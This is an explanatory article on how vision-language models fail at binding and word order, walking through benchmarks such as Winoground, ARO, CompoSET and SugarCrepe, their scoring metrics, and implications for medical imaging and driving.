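# Surprising failures of vision-language models and trust in their use for medicine and driving

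## How vision-language models work and how they are tested

A vision-language model (VLM) is a computer model that takes in both images and text. Some VLMs score how well a sentence fits a picture, and others answer questions about a picture. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave several VLMs a picture of a horse eating grass and two captions, "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". BLIP, then among the strongest models of its kind, assigned the second caption a probability of 81%.

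The two captions contain the same words with subject and object exchanged, which is called a *role swap*. People find the mistake odd because anyone who can point to the horse and the grass can also say which of them is eating. A person or a program could also choose the right caption without the picture, just by knowing that grass does not eat horses. That makes the error more surprising, but it also makes the pair a poor test of vision.

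Researchers and companies propose using VLMs in medicine and driving, where this kind of confusion could do harm. In medicine, the model would answer a doctor's question about a scan ("Is there fluid around the left lung?") or draft a report for a radiologist to correct and sign. In driving, it would describe the scene ahead, explain why the car is braking, or plan the next manoeuvre, either as an instruction such as "slow down and let the cyclist pass" or as a path for the car to follow. In both fields, the whole error can be one wrong word, as when a report places the fluid around the right lung instead of the left or a plan lets the wrong vehicle go first.

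### The contrastive encoder

Most VLMs are foundation models or contain one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced that term for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Reusing one model saves a lot of work, but any defect in it passes to every system built on it.

One of their examples is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP is a *contrastive encoder*. It consists of two networks: one turns an image into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training pushes the vectors of an image and its own caption towards the same direction and those of mismatched pairs apart. The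 score for how well an image vector *v* and a text vector *t* fit is their cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

The upper part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The lower part divides by the lengths of both vectors, so that only their directions count. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Take an invented image vector for the grazing horse, (2, 2, 1), which has length 3, and three invented captions:

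| Caption | Vector | Length | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the horse is eating the grass" | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 8 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| "the grass is eating the horse" | (6, 6, 7) | 11 | 31 | 31 / (3 × 11) = 0.94 |
| "a bus in the rain" | (1, −2, 2) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the model would easily reject the bus but still pick the wrong horse caption, by a margin of 0.05. Real CLIP vectors have between 512 and 1,024 numbers, but the procedure is the same. The model compares image and text only at this step, so if a caption's vector does not record who eats whom, no later step can recover that information.

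That does not matter for many purposes. To sort photographs, a user writes a caption for each category ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat") and picks the one most similar to each photograph. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of an older, specially trained network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without any of the 1.28 million labelled examples the older network had learned from. This success at naming objects is part of why the failure on the horse looks so strange.

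### The generative VLM and what it inherits

A *generative VLM* answers in text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one such model, Qwen3-VL, which has the usual three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A connector, in this case a two-layer network, merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one vector of the size that the language model uses for words and pieces of words. The language model then takes in these vectors along with the question and writes its answer one piece at a time. The Qwen Team adjusted only the connector in the first stage of joint training, then trained all three parts together in later stages. The language model had already learned a great deal about which words usually follow which in text before it received any images.

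Developers commonly build a vision-language model by attaching the image half of a contrastive encoder to a language model. The image encoder of Qwen3-VL, for example, began as SigLIP 2, a contrastive encoder of the same family as CLIP. These encoders learn to match images with captions. *From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that they therefore keep the general meaning of a picture but discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial structure. The language model would then have to reason without those details.

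*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) gives evidence that generative VLMs inherit weaknesses from CLIP's image encoder. The researchers searched for pairs of photographs that CLIP encodes almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, encodes differently (similarity below 0.6). They wrote 300 plain questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. Models were scored by pair, and a pair counted only if both answers were correct. All the 2023 VLMs tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then sorted the questions into nine kinds of visual detail. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two generative VLMs that use CLIP's image encoder, tended to do badly on the same kinds as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. However, a correlation across only nine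 kinds of detail is weak evidence, and some kinds may be hard for any model.

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, found that generative models inherit CLIP's weaknesses only in part. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder with its weights unchanged, on photographs that differ in little except where an object stands, such as a dog to the left or right of a table. On one set of left-right photographs, CLIP chose the right caption for 49.0% of the images, which is about chance, and LLaVA-1.5 did so for 96.6%. The encoder's output therefore contained the object's position, but CLIP's method of matching images to captions did not recover it. The difference lies largely in how much of that output each model uses. CLIP compares one summary vector with the caption, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives the vectors of all 576 patches.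 When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary vector alone, its accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 84.5% for their own copy of the full design.

So an error in CLIP does not by itself predict the same error in a generative VLM that contains CLIP's encoder. Still, LLaVA-1.5 solved only 36.0% of the pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, and the choice of encoder continues to matter in newer models. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with three small language models. Before any joint training, they measured how well each encoder's vectors agreed with those of the language model. This measure predicted the ranking of the finished models with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.90. The ranking was based on average scores across eleven benchmarks, so the result does not show whether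 a particular weakness carries over. Some VLMs, such as Gemma 4 12B and the NEO-ov model of Diao and colleagues, have no separate encoder and feed patches of the picture almost directly into the language model. The makers of commercial systems such as GPT-4V have not disclosed the architecture, so outsiders can only guess whether these systems inherit weaknesses from an encoder.

### The vocabulary of the tests

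The horse example is a case of *image-text matching*, which means choosing the caption that fits an image or the image that fits a caption. A contrastive encoder picks the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. For a generative VLM, Li and colleagues asked the model whether the figure shows the caption and used the probability of the answer "yes" as the score.

The horse example tests *binding*, which means keeping track of which attribute or role belongs to which object. In another pair from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a model with good binding can tell "the black jacket and the blue sky" from "the blue jacket and the black sky". Tests of binding need *hard negatives*, which are wrong captions or images that differ from the right one in a single respect. For a photograph of a dog behind a tree, "a bus in the rain" is an easy negative and "the tree is behind the dog" is a hard one.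 A model that recognises only dogs and trees can reject the easy negative, but it has no basis for choosing between the hard one and the correct caption.

A further difficulty with generative VLMs is the *language prior*, which is what a model would answer from the wording of the question alone. When asked the colour of a banana, a language model will tend to answer "yellow", whatever the photograph shows. The opposite is *visual grounding*, which means that the answer depends on the relevant evidence in the image. For example, the answer to "Is the traffic light red?" should change when the light changes, but not when the colour of the house behind it does.

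Two procedures help to tell them apart. In a *text-only control*, the experimenter asks the model questions such as "What colour is the banana?" without the image and records how often it answers correctly. In an *image intervention*, the experimenter keeps the question the same but changes, hides or removes the image, for instance by covering the traffic light with a grey square.

### What accuracy measures

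Accuracy is the share of questions in a set for which the model's answer matches the answer key. How impressive a score is depends on how well a model could do without using the images. Random guessing gets 50% on average with two options and 25% with four, but other methods can score higher. If the right answer to 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs is "no", a program that always prints "no" gets 80%. The wording of a question can also hint at the answer, for example if questions that mention a "suspicious shadow" have the answer "yes" more often than others.

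If a VLM scores 85% on this set with the radiographs and 80% in the text-only control, the 85% is not proof that it can read radiographs, because only the five-point difference needs the image to explain it. But this doesn't mean the model ignores the radiographs in 80 cases out of 100. When it has the image, it may well use it and reach an answer that the wording would also have suggested.

Models can get much of an answer right without seeing the image. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) replaced pictures of documents with a uniform grey image and measured the share of digits that models got right in answers about those documents. In a model with a pretrained image encoder, the share fell from 90% to 62%, so the model still got most digits right without the document, though whole numbers would be harder to guess. In models without such an encoder, the real document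 added only two to three points. During training, the prediction error of one of these models on document texts fell by 0.83 nats (a unit for such errors), but using the grey image never raised the error by more than 0.11 nats. Almost all the progress was in language, and a score computed only with the real images would not have shown this.

When a grey rectangle replaces an image, performance might drop because the input is unlike anything in the training data, rather than because information is missing. Ge and colleagues checked this by substituting another document of the same type. The error of the model with the encoder then rose by 0.89 nats, compared with 0.82 for the grey image, so the strangeness of the input is an unlikely explanation. They also cut the pictures into patches and shuffled them, which keeps the colours and small shapes but destroys the arrangement. On shuffled pictures,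 the models with and without the encoder had nearly the same error for five of six types of image. The encoder's advantage therefore came from the arrangement of the picture, which also determines left and right and the order of digits in a number. Even a clear effect of an intervention does not establish visual grounding, since an answer about a lung may change with the radiograph because of a hospital's label in the corner of the film.

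An experimenter can also build the intervention into the questions by offering the same two captions with two different images. Li and colleagues did this with their left-right photographs and counted how often a model chose correctly for both images of a pair. CLIP did so in only 1.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. In about 94% of pairs, it chose the same caption for both photographs and was therefore right exactly once. This follows from the 1.9% and CLIP's 49.0% accuracy on single images, which alone would suggest that it was guessing.

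## The Winoground test of captions with swapped roles

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test that offers two captions with two images. It added to this design the requirement that both captions contain the same words in a different order. A model that only checks whether the words fit the picture therefore has no basis for choosing between the captions. Common knowledge, which was enough for the horse and the grass, doesn't help either, because it favours the same caption for both images.

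### The items

Four experts in computational linguistics and vision-and-language research wrote the captions by hand and searched Getty Images, a commercial picture library, for photographs to go with them. They produced 400 items, each with two images and two captions. Three of the caption pairs are:

- "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants"
- "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug"
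- "the person with the ponytail packs stuff and other buys it" and "the person with the ponytail buys stuff and other packs it"

The lightbulb pair is a plain role swap. In the second pair, the mug and the grass swap roles as container and content. In the third, the people keep their places in the sentence and the verbs switch, which also swaps who does what.

Thrush and colleagues sorted the items by the kind of words swapped. The 141 "object" swaps exchange noun phrases such as "a mug" and "some grass", and the 233 "relation" swaps exchange verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs. The remaining 26 items combine both kinds of swap or turn a word into another part of speech, as in "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire". Results for object and relation swaps are only a rough guide to how well a model handles roles, because the categories do not cleanly separate role swaps from other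 swaps. For example, the item with the ponytail counts as a relation swap, although its captions differ in who does what.

### Three scores and what guessing earns

The model gives one number to each of the four combinations of image and caption, usually a cosine similarity or the probability of "yes". If $s_{ij}$ is the number for image *i* with caption *j*, the correct pairs are $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$. Each of the three scores is the share of items that meet a condition:

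| Score | Condition | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | Each image scores higher with its own caption: $s_{11}>s_{12}$ and $s_{22}>s_{21}$ | 1/4 |
| Image score | Each caption scores higher with its own image: $s_{11}>s_{21}$ and $s_{22}>s_{12}$ | 1/4 |
| Group score | All four comparisons come out right | 1/6 |

A model that produced random numbers would win each comparison half the time. The two comparisons in the text score have no number in common, so the chance of winning both is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the same holds for the image score. The chance level for the group score is higher than 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 because the text and image comparisons use the same four numbers, so a model that wins one kind is more likely to win the other. Delisle and Perona (2026) calculate it in *CompoSET* by counting cases. A model passes the group condition exactly when the two correct pairs have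 the two highest numbers. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders of the four numbers, so the chance level is 4/24, or 16.7%.

Suppose a model gives these similarities for one item:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Image 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The item fails the text condition because image 1 scores higher with the wrong caption (0.31) than with its own (0.30), although image 2 scores higher with its own caption (0.29 against 0.25). It also fails the image condition because caption 2 scores higher with image 1 (0.31) than with its own image (0.29). The group score is therefore 0.

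Yet the scores of the two correct pairs add up to 0.59, and those of the two wrong pairs to only 0.56. Caption 2 scores higher than caption 1 with both images, but by 0.01 with image 1 and by 0.04 with image 2. The scores therefore contain some information about which caption belongs with which image. This information is hidden because image 1 scores higher with either caption and caption 2 scores higher with either image. The main dispute about the test is whether a model deserves credit for it.

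### The results of 2022

Thrush and colleagues tested 17 versions of models current at the time. The table gives the scores of four of them in per cent, with the group score shown both overall and separately for object and relation swaps.

| | Text | Image | Group | Group, object swaps | Group, relation swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 88.7 | 86.7 |
| Random numbers | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
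| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| VisualBERT | 15.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

All 17 models had a group score below chance. Only the large version of ViLLA paired the lightbulb captions correctly, by a margin of 0.00013. Object swaps were about as hard as relation swaps for most models. CLIP was a partial exception, with a text score of 34.8% on object swaps and 22.8% on relation swaps.

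The worked example shows how trained models could do worse than random numbers. If one image scores higher with both captions, the model fails the item, however well it tells the captions apart. Random numbers produce this pattern in half of all items, and a model with a strong leaning towards certain images produces it more often. Thrush and colleagues saw this pattern most clearly in items whose two photographs came from the same series, with the same people and a similar background. Most models had a group score of 0% on these items. On the left-right photographs of Li and colleagues, CLIP showed the same kind of leaning, but towards certain captions instead of images.

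The human figure comes from crowd workers, who saw one image and one caption at a time and answered whether they matched. At least ten people judged each of the 1,600 combinations. Thrush and colleagues used the share who said "yes" as each combination's match score, then applied the same three conditions as for the models. The 85.5% is the result under the strict group score, and it is a cautious estimate of what people can do because nobody saw the two images side by side.

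### Items that are hard for other reasons

A model can fail a Winoground item without confusing any roles, as Diwan, Berry and colleagues objected in *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022). According to Delisle and Perona's summary of the paper, some items are hard because they need common sense, some because their pictures are ambiguous, and some because they depend on recognising fine detail.

One Winoground caption for a picture of a zebra, "it starts with Z and ends with A", tests spelling. Another item contrasts "there are three people and two windows" with "there are two people and three windows", so the model has to count. By contrast, a model can tell a "fire truck" from a "truck fire" simply by recognising objects. On the 26 items in this mixed category, CLIP reached a text score of 80.8%, higher than the crowd workers' 76.9%.

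For this reason, a group score of 8% does not mean that CLIP confuses roles in 92% of cases. The objection does not account for the gap between models and people, since people solved most of the same items, but it leaves unclear which ability the models lacked.

The photographs are a further problem, according to Delisle and Perona. The experts looked for a picture to fit each caption separately, so the two pictures in an item often differ in setting, layout and style as well as in what the item tests. In tests of this kind, about 97% of the pixels differ on average. A model may therefore pass or fail because of the background. Their own test, CompoSET, has 1,776 pairs of generated images that differ in a single detail and, on average, in only 8% of their pixels.

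Delisle and Perona tested 22 contrastive encoders on CompoSET, and the best had a group score of 13.9%, still below chance. This suggests that unrelated backgrounds are not the main reason for the low scores on Winoground. When one object changed colour, for example from a red tin to a blue tin, the encoders scored between 17.2% and 52.4%. When two objects exchanged colours, 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less. The scenes and the property were the same in both cases, so the extra difficulty lies in binding each colour to its object.

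The scores alone do not establish Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours. As in the worked example, a group score below chance can also come from a general preference for one image or caption. CompoSET also provides little evidence about roles, because only 45 of its pairs swap the roles of two participants, fewer than the 50 that its makers wanted for each type of change.

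### Group matching and the comparison with people

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score itself makes models look worse than they are. They propose *group matching*, which compares the totals of the two possible pairings. An item counts as solved if

$$s_{11}+s_{22}>s_{12}+s_{21}$$

The worked example passes, with 0.59 against 0.56. There are only two ways to pair two images with two captions, so random numbers pass 50% of the time, up from 16.7%.

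Changing the metric raises scores greatly. On Winoground, GPT-4.1, a generative VLM from OpenAI, went from 69.75% under the group score to 91.38% under group matching. SigLIP-B16, a contrastive encoder, went from 10.25% to 67%, and CLIP-B16 from 7.25% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as the first on Winoground to surpass the human score of 85.5%.

That comparison is unfair to the humans, because their 85.5% is a group score, which is stricter than the group matching used for GPT-4.1's 91.38%. By group score, GPT-4.1 is about 16 points behind. Under group matching, the human result would be at least 85.5% and probably higher. It can't be lower, because any item that passes all four comparisons also has the higher total for the correct pairing. In one item, all ten crowd workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs, and the item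 failed because of this tie. Under group matching, the tie adds equally to both pairings, and the item passes because the workers favoured the correct photograph for the other caption. Nobody can say whether GPT-4.1 is ahead of people on group matching until someone recalculates the human score in the same way.

The rise for the encoders also looks smaller once the chance level is taken into account. Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, measured several encoders by each of these standards:

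| | Group score (chance 16.7%) | Text score (chance 25%) | Group matching (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 9.0% | 31.0% | 64.5% |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 12.3% | 37.3% | 70.0% |

CLIP scores below chance on the first measure, 6 points above it on the second and 14.5 points above it on the third. So its vectors carry some information about word order, but not much.

Anudeep and Poddar also worked out how much of the failure comes from the general leaning towards one image. CLIP failed the image condition on 355 of the 400 items, and in 213 of these (60%) the correct pairing already had the higher total. They then removed the leaning by subtracting from each image vector the part that points in the average direction of the two captions. What remains has equal and opposite similarities to the two captions, such as +0.02 and −0.02. The caption that scored higher for an image still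 does. But if each image scores higher with its own caption, each caption now has a positive similarity to its own image and a negative one to the other, so the item passes all four comparisons.

The group score therefore becomes equal to the text score. For CLIP, it rises from 9% to 31% without any change to the model. The item with the captions "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people" fails before this correction and passes after it. In the other 69% of items, CLIP rates at least one image as more similar to the wrong caption, and no correction of this kind can change that. One of these items reverses who is kissing whom.

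This distinction matters because a doctor or a car usually has only one image. Suppose that the two images in the worked example are chest radiographs of two patients, caption 1 is "fluid around the left lung" and caption 2 is "fluid around the right lung". The model would choose "right" for both patients and be wrong about the first. Group matching would still count the item as solved, because it relies on each caption belonging to exactly one of the two images. A radiologist with a single radiograph has no such guarantee, since the fluid may be on both sides or there may be none. A car with one camera frame also has no second frame in which the van and the cyclist have changed places. Zhu and colleagues note that group matching gives the same result as the ordinary score when there is one image and several captions.

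They also use group matching to train models during the test, a method they call *test-time matching*. For every item, the model chooses the pairing with the higher total. It then trains on its own choices as if they were correct, starting with the items where the totals differ most, usually 15% to 30% of them. The procedure repeats with a lower threshold for this difference until it covers nearly all the items. This raised SigLIP-B16's score on Winoground from 67% to 72.5%. The model isn't given the right answers, but it learns from the test images, and the method again relies on the images coming in matching sets.

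Zhu and colleagues tried to relax this condition by mixing all of Winoground's images and captions into one large pool. SigLIP-B16 assigned 44.4% of the images correctly before training and 46.8% after. That is a respectable result with so many captions to choose from, but each image still has exactly one matching caption in the pool. A test of spatial words with one image and four captions gives better evidence for the training method, because the metric makes no difference there. Training raised accuracy on this test by up to 85.7% of its starting value. So some of the benefit is real, but a hospital would still need a batch of images with suitable candidate captions to use the method.

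### Where models stand now

Contrastive encoders have improved only slowly. In Delisle and Perona's comparison of 14 of them, a version of SigLIP 2 had the highest Winoground group score, 15.2%, which is still below chance. Encoders that process the image and caption together can do better. Both versions of the model in *BEiTScore* (2026) scored above chance. Joint processing alone is not enough, though, since VinVL and UNITER also used it and scored below chance in 2022.

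Generative VLMs have made much more progress. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports a group score of 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a fairly small open model, compared with 27.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Bhattacharya raised Qwen's score to 66.0% by using a program to parse each caption into triples of subject, relation and object, such as (plants, surrounding, lightbulb). The model first selects the triples relevant to the image, then uses them to decide whether the caption fits. When Bhattacharya gave LLaVA all the triples in a single prompt, its score fell to 20.3%.

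Bhattacharya mistakenly gives the chance level of the group score as 6.3%, or 1/16. He also describes the scoring of Qwen3-VL in two ways, once as a similarity between vectors and once as the probability of "yes", so it is unclear which method produced the 62.8%. The score is still far above both the mistaken and the correct chance level, and it is close to GPT-4.1's 69.75%.

Bhattacharya also swapped the subject and object in the captions and reran the test. Qwen3-VL's group score fell from 62.8% to 43.0%, while CLIP's fell from 9.0% to 7.5%. In the plants and lightbulb item, the swap turns each caption into the other, so a model that reads roles correctly should now fail. But "it's a fire truck" has no subject and object to swap. The drop shows that Qwen3-VL is sensitive to roles, but measuring how often it gets them right would require separate figures for each kind of caption.

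There appears to be no published Winoground score for a frontier model of late 2026. One reason may be that the usual method needs the probability that a model assigns to "yes". GPT-5 did not provide such probabilities when Zhu and colleagues wrote, so they used GPT-4.1. Delisle and Perona avoided the problem by asking commercial models to choose between two options. On 200 items from CompoSET, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a group score of 42.5%, compared with 13.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The order of the options strongly affected the answers. When Gemini had to pick the right image for a caption, it succeeded 76.5% of the time if that image came first and 30.0% if it came second. Delisle and Perona therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. Their scores are not comparable with Winoground scores because the images, questions and scoring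 all differ.

The clearest recent evidence on roles comes from a simpler test. Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, generated 192 images in which a person in red does something to a person in blue, or the reverse. Both are equally plausible, so a model can't use common knowledge to guess who is acting. They asked each model who performs the action in the image, who performs it according to a sentence, and whether the sentence describes the image correctly. The sentences were in six languages, and half named the person acted upon before the person acting, as in "Blue is pushed by red".

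Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect throughout, and InternVL3.5-38B was right at least 90% of the time in every language when the sentence named the person acted upon first. Swapping the roles of two clearly marked people is therefore no longer a general obstacle for generative VLMs. But some actions remain hard to read from a still picture. InternVL3.5-8B identified the chaser in only one of 16 images of chasing. In *LaViSA* (2026), a test with ambiguous sentences, a model made a similar mistake. It missed that a cat was chasing a chicken and took the cat for a lion's target, apparently because the cat was a step ahead of the lion.

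Other models failed because they misunderstood the sentence. Qwen2.5-VL-32B recognised who was acting in 99.4% of the images after Abtahi and Maksud excluded the chasing scenes. But when a German sentence named the person acted upon first, the model correctly judged whether the sentence matched the image in only 18.8% of cases. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model must usually have reversed the roles. It also had trouble with these sentences without an image.

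Qwen3-VL-8B identified the person acting in 99.0% of the images and in all the Turkish sentences that named the person acted upon first, but it was right only 65.1% of the time when asked whether an image and a sentence matched. Abtahi and Maksud note that a general tendency to favour one answer may explain part of this gap. Telling models to work out both roles before answering did not reliably help, and often made the Qwen3 results worse. Taking Qwen3-VL-8B's separate answers for the image and the sentence and comparing them outside the model would have given the right result almost every time.

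## Why image-text training can ignore word order

Winoground has only 400 items, too few to measure how well a model handles a particular word such as "behind" or "eating". Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who devised the horse and grass example, therefore built a much larger test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). They used it to investigate why models trained on huge numbers of captions do not learn what word order means, and concluded that the training never required it. Later work supports this explanation but found their remedy much less effective than they had reported.

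### The ARO benchmark

ARO has more than 50,000 cases, each with one image and two or more captions. Its relation and attribute tests use Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 images with labels for objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For each case, a program cut out the smallest rectangle containing two labelled objects and filled in a template to produce a right and a wrong caption. The three kinds of test are:

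- **Relation** (23,937 cases, 48 relations): "the dog is behind the tree" or "the tree is behind the dog".
- **Attribute** (28,748 cases, 117 pairs of attributes): "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door".
- **Order**: a caption from COCO or Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs, against four scrambled versions of it. One of these turns "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" into "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene".

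Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested four models of the time. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

| | Relation (chance 50) | Attribute (chance 50) | Order, COCO (chance 20) | Order, Flickr30k (chance 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59 | 62 | 46 | 59 |
| BLIP | 59 | 88 | 32 | 37 |
| X-VLM | 73 | 87 | 36 | 47 |
| FLAVA | 24 | 73 | 4 | 13 |

BLIP and X-VLM were good at linking attributes to objects, but no model was good at everything. FLAVA must have registered word order in some way, because it scored only 24% on relations. A model that ignored order completely would give both captions of a relation case the same score and be right half the time by chance. The common description of these models as treating a caption as a "bag of words", a collection without any order, is therefore not literally true of all four.

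The relation score weights all 48 relations equally, which hides a weakness on two of them. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up 15,482 of the cases, nearly two thirds, and all four models scored between 49% and 52% on them.

### The contrastive loss with four captions

A contrastive encoder learns from batches of image-caption pairs. At each step, the training program computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image *i* with every caption *j* in the batch. It then calculates a *loss*, a number that is high when the model matches images and captions badly, and adjusts the model to lower it. For a batch of *N* pairs, the image-to-text half of the loss is

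$$L_{\text{image-to-text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the image's own caption among all captions in the batch. If this probability is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the image adds nothing to the loss. The scale *α* is positive and determines how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probability. The text-to-image half uses the probability that the model assigns to a caption's own image among all images in the batch. The full contrastive loss is the average of the two halves.

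Now take an invented model that knows only which words a caption contains. It ignores small words such as "the" and "in", and it represents each image by the words that describe it. For a batch of four pairs, the cosine similarities are:

| | "the horse is eating the grass" | "a dog lying in the grass" | "a man riding a horse" | "a bus in the rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image of the horse | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
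| Image of the dog | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Image of the man | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image of the bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every image has the highest similarity with its own caption. With *α* = 10, the model gives the right caption for the horse a probability of 99.7%, and the loss for the whole batch is 0.0014, compared with 1.39 for random guessing among four captions. Further training on this batch can barely reduce the loss, even though the model does not represent who is eating whom.

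Suppose someone adds a fifth caption, "the grass is eating the horse". It contains the same words as the first, so its similarity with the image of the horse is also 1. The probability of the right caption drops to about 50%, and the image-to-text loss rises from 0.0014 to 0.175. The model has to use word order to bring the loss back down, because getting better at recognising horses and grass raises both similarities equally.

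In ordinary training, this fifth caption almost never appears. Captions in a batch belong to real photographs, and no photograph shows grass eating a horse. A photograph could show a tree behind a dog, but it would help only if it landed in the same batch as one of a dog behind a tree. CLIP's batches held about 32,000 pairs, but *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that training batches rarely contain hard negatives that would reveal a model treating captions as bags of words. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) gives a theoretical version of the problem, called "composition nonidentifiability", in which the training data do not determine whether a text encoder records how the parts of a caption fit together.

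The example shows only that a model could do well without word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether real models do, using Flickr30k, where a model has to find the right image for a caption among 1,000. With normal captions, CLIP picked the right image 59.1% of the time. When they shuffled all the words, so that a caption might read "eating the grass horse the", it was still right 42.3% of the time. BLIP fell from 86.9% to 77.0%. When they cut each image into nine pieces and shuffled those instead of the words, CLIP was right 41.1% of the time.

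Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such losses marginal, which understates CLIP's loss of about 17 points. Some of that loss may come from the strangeness of scrambled text rather than the missing word order. But CLIP still did far better than random choice, which would succeed only 0.1% of the time, so most of its ability to find images evidently doesn't depend on word order. A company that tested its model only this way would hardly notice the defect.

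### NegCLIP and training with hard negatives

If the missing captions are the cause, adding them should help. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on COCO with two additions to each batch and called the result NegCLIP. First, they added a wrong caption for each image, made by a program that swapped nouns, verbs or other elements of the correct one. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". Second, they added images that were very similar, as measured by CLIP, to those already in the batch, along with their captions.

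A batch with *N* images then has 2*N* captions, and each image has to pick its own from all of them. The wrong captions play no part in the text-to-image half of the loss, because they have no matching image. To separate the effect of the hard negatives from that of extra training, the researchers also trained a copy of CLIP on COCO without them. The results in per cent were:

| | CLIP | CLIP with extra training only | NegCLIP |
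|---|---|---|---|
| ARO relation | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| ARO attribute | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| ARO order, COCO | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| ARO order, Flickr30k | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| Finding the image for a COCO caption | 30 | 42 | 41 |
| Recognising objects in ImageNet | 75 | 74 | 72 |

The middle column is the paper's best evidence for its explanation. Extra training with the ordinary loss raised CLIP's score for finding images by 12 points but lowered its score on word order in COCO captions by 10. A model can therefore get better at the task it trains for while getting worse at word order. Li, Huang and Tian (2026), in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, found the same with their own copy of CLIP, whose score on ARO's order tests fell from 54.1% to 49.1%. In both studies, however, the relation score rose by about five points, so ordinary training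 does help with some of what ARO measures.

NegCLIP's 81% on relations looks less impressive when broken down by relation. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 99% on "wearing" and from 57% to 100% on "eating", but it stayed at 50% on "to the left of" and "to the right of" and fell from 56% to 29% on "behind". If every case had counted equally, NegCLIP's relation score would have been at most about 68%. A shirt can't wear a person, so common knowledge is enough to get most cases of "wearing" right, but not to tell whether a lamp is to the left of a chair. This pattern suggests that NegCLIP learned which word order is plausible more than which one fits the picture.

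### What the wrong captions gave away

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this suspicion with two text-only programs, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that rates its grammar. Choosing the caption with the higher rating beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of the ten tasks in ARO and two similar benchmarks. One of their examples of a nonsensical wrong caption is "The grass is eating the horse".

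Their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, removes these clues in three steps. First, ChatGPT rewrites a COCO caption into a wrong but sensible one. For example, it turned "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" into "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman". People then remove rewritten captions that happen to fit the image. Finally, a program selects cases so that the right caption sounds better than the wrong one exactly as often as it sounds worse. On the resulting 7,512 cases, the two text-only programs score about 50%, which is chance.

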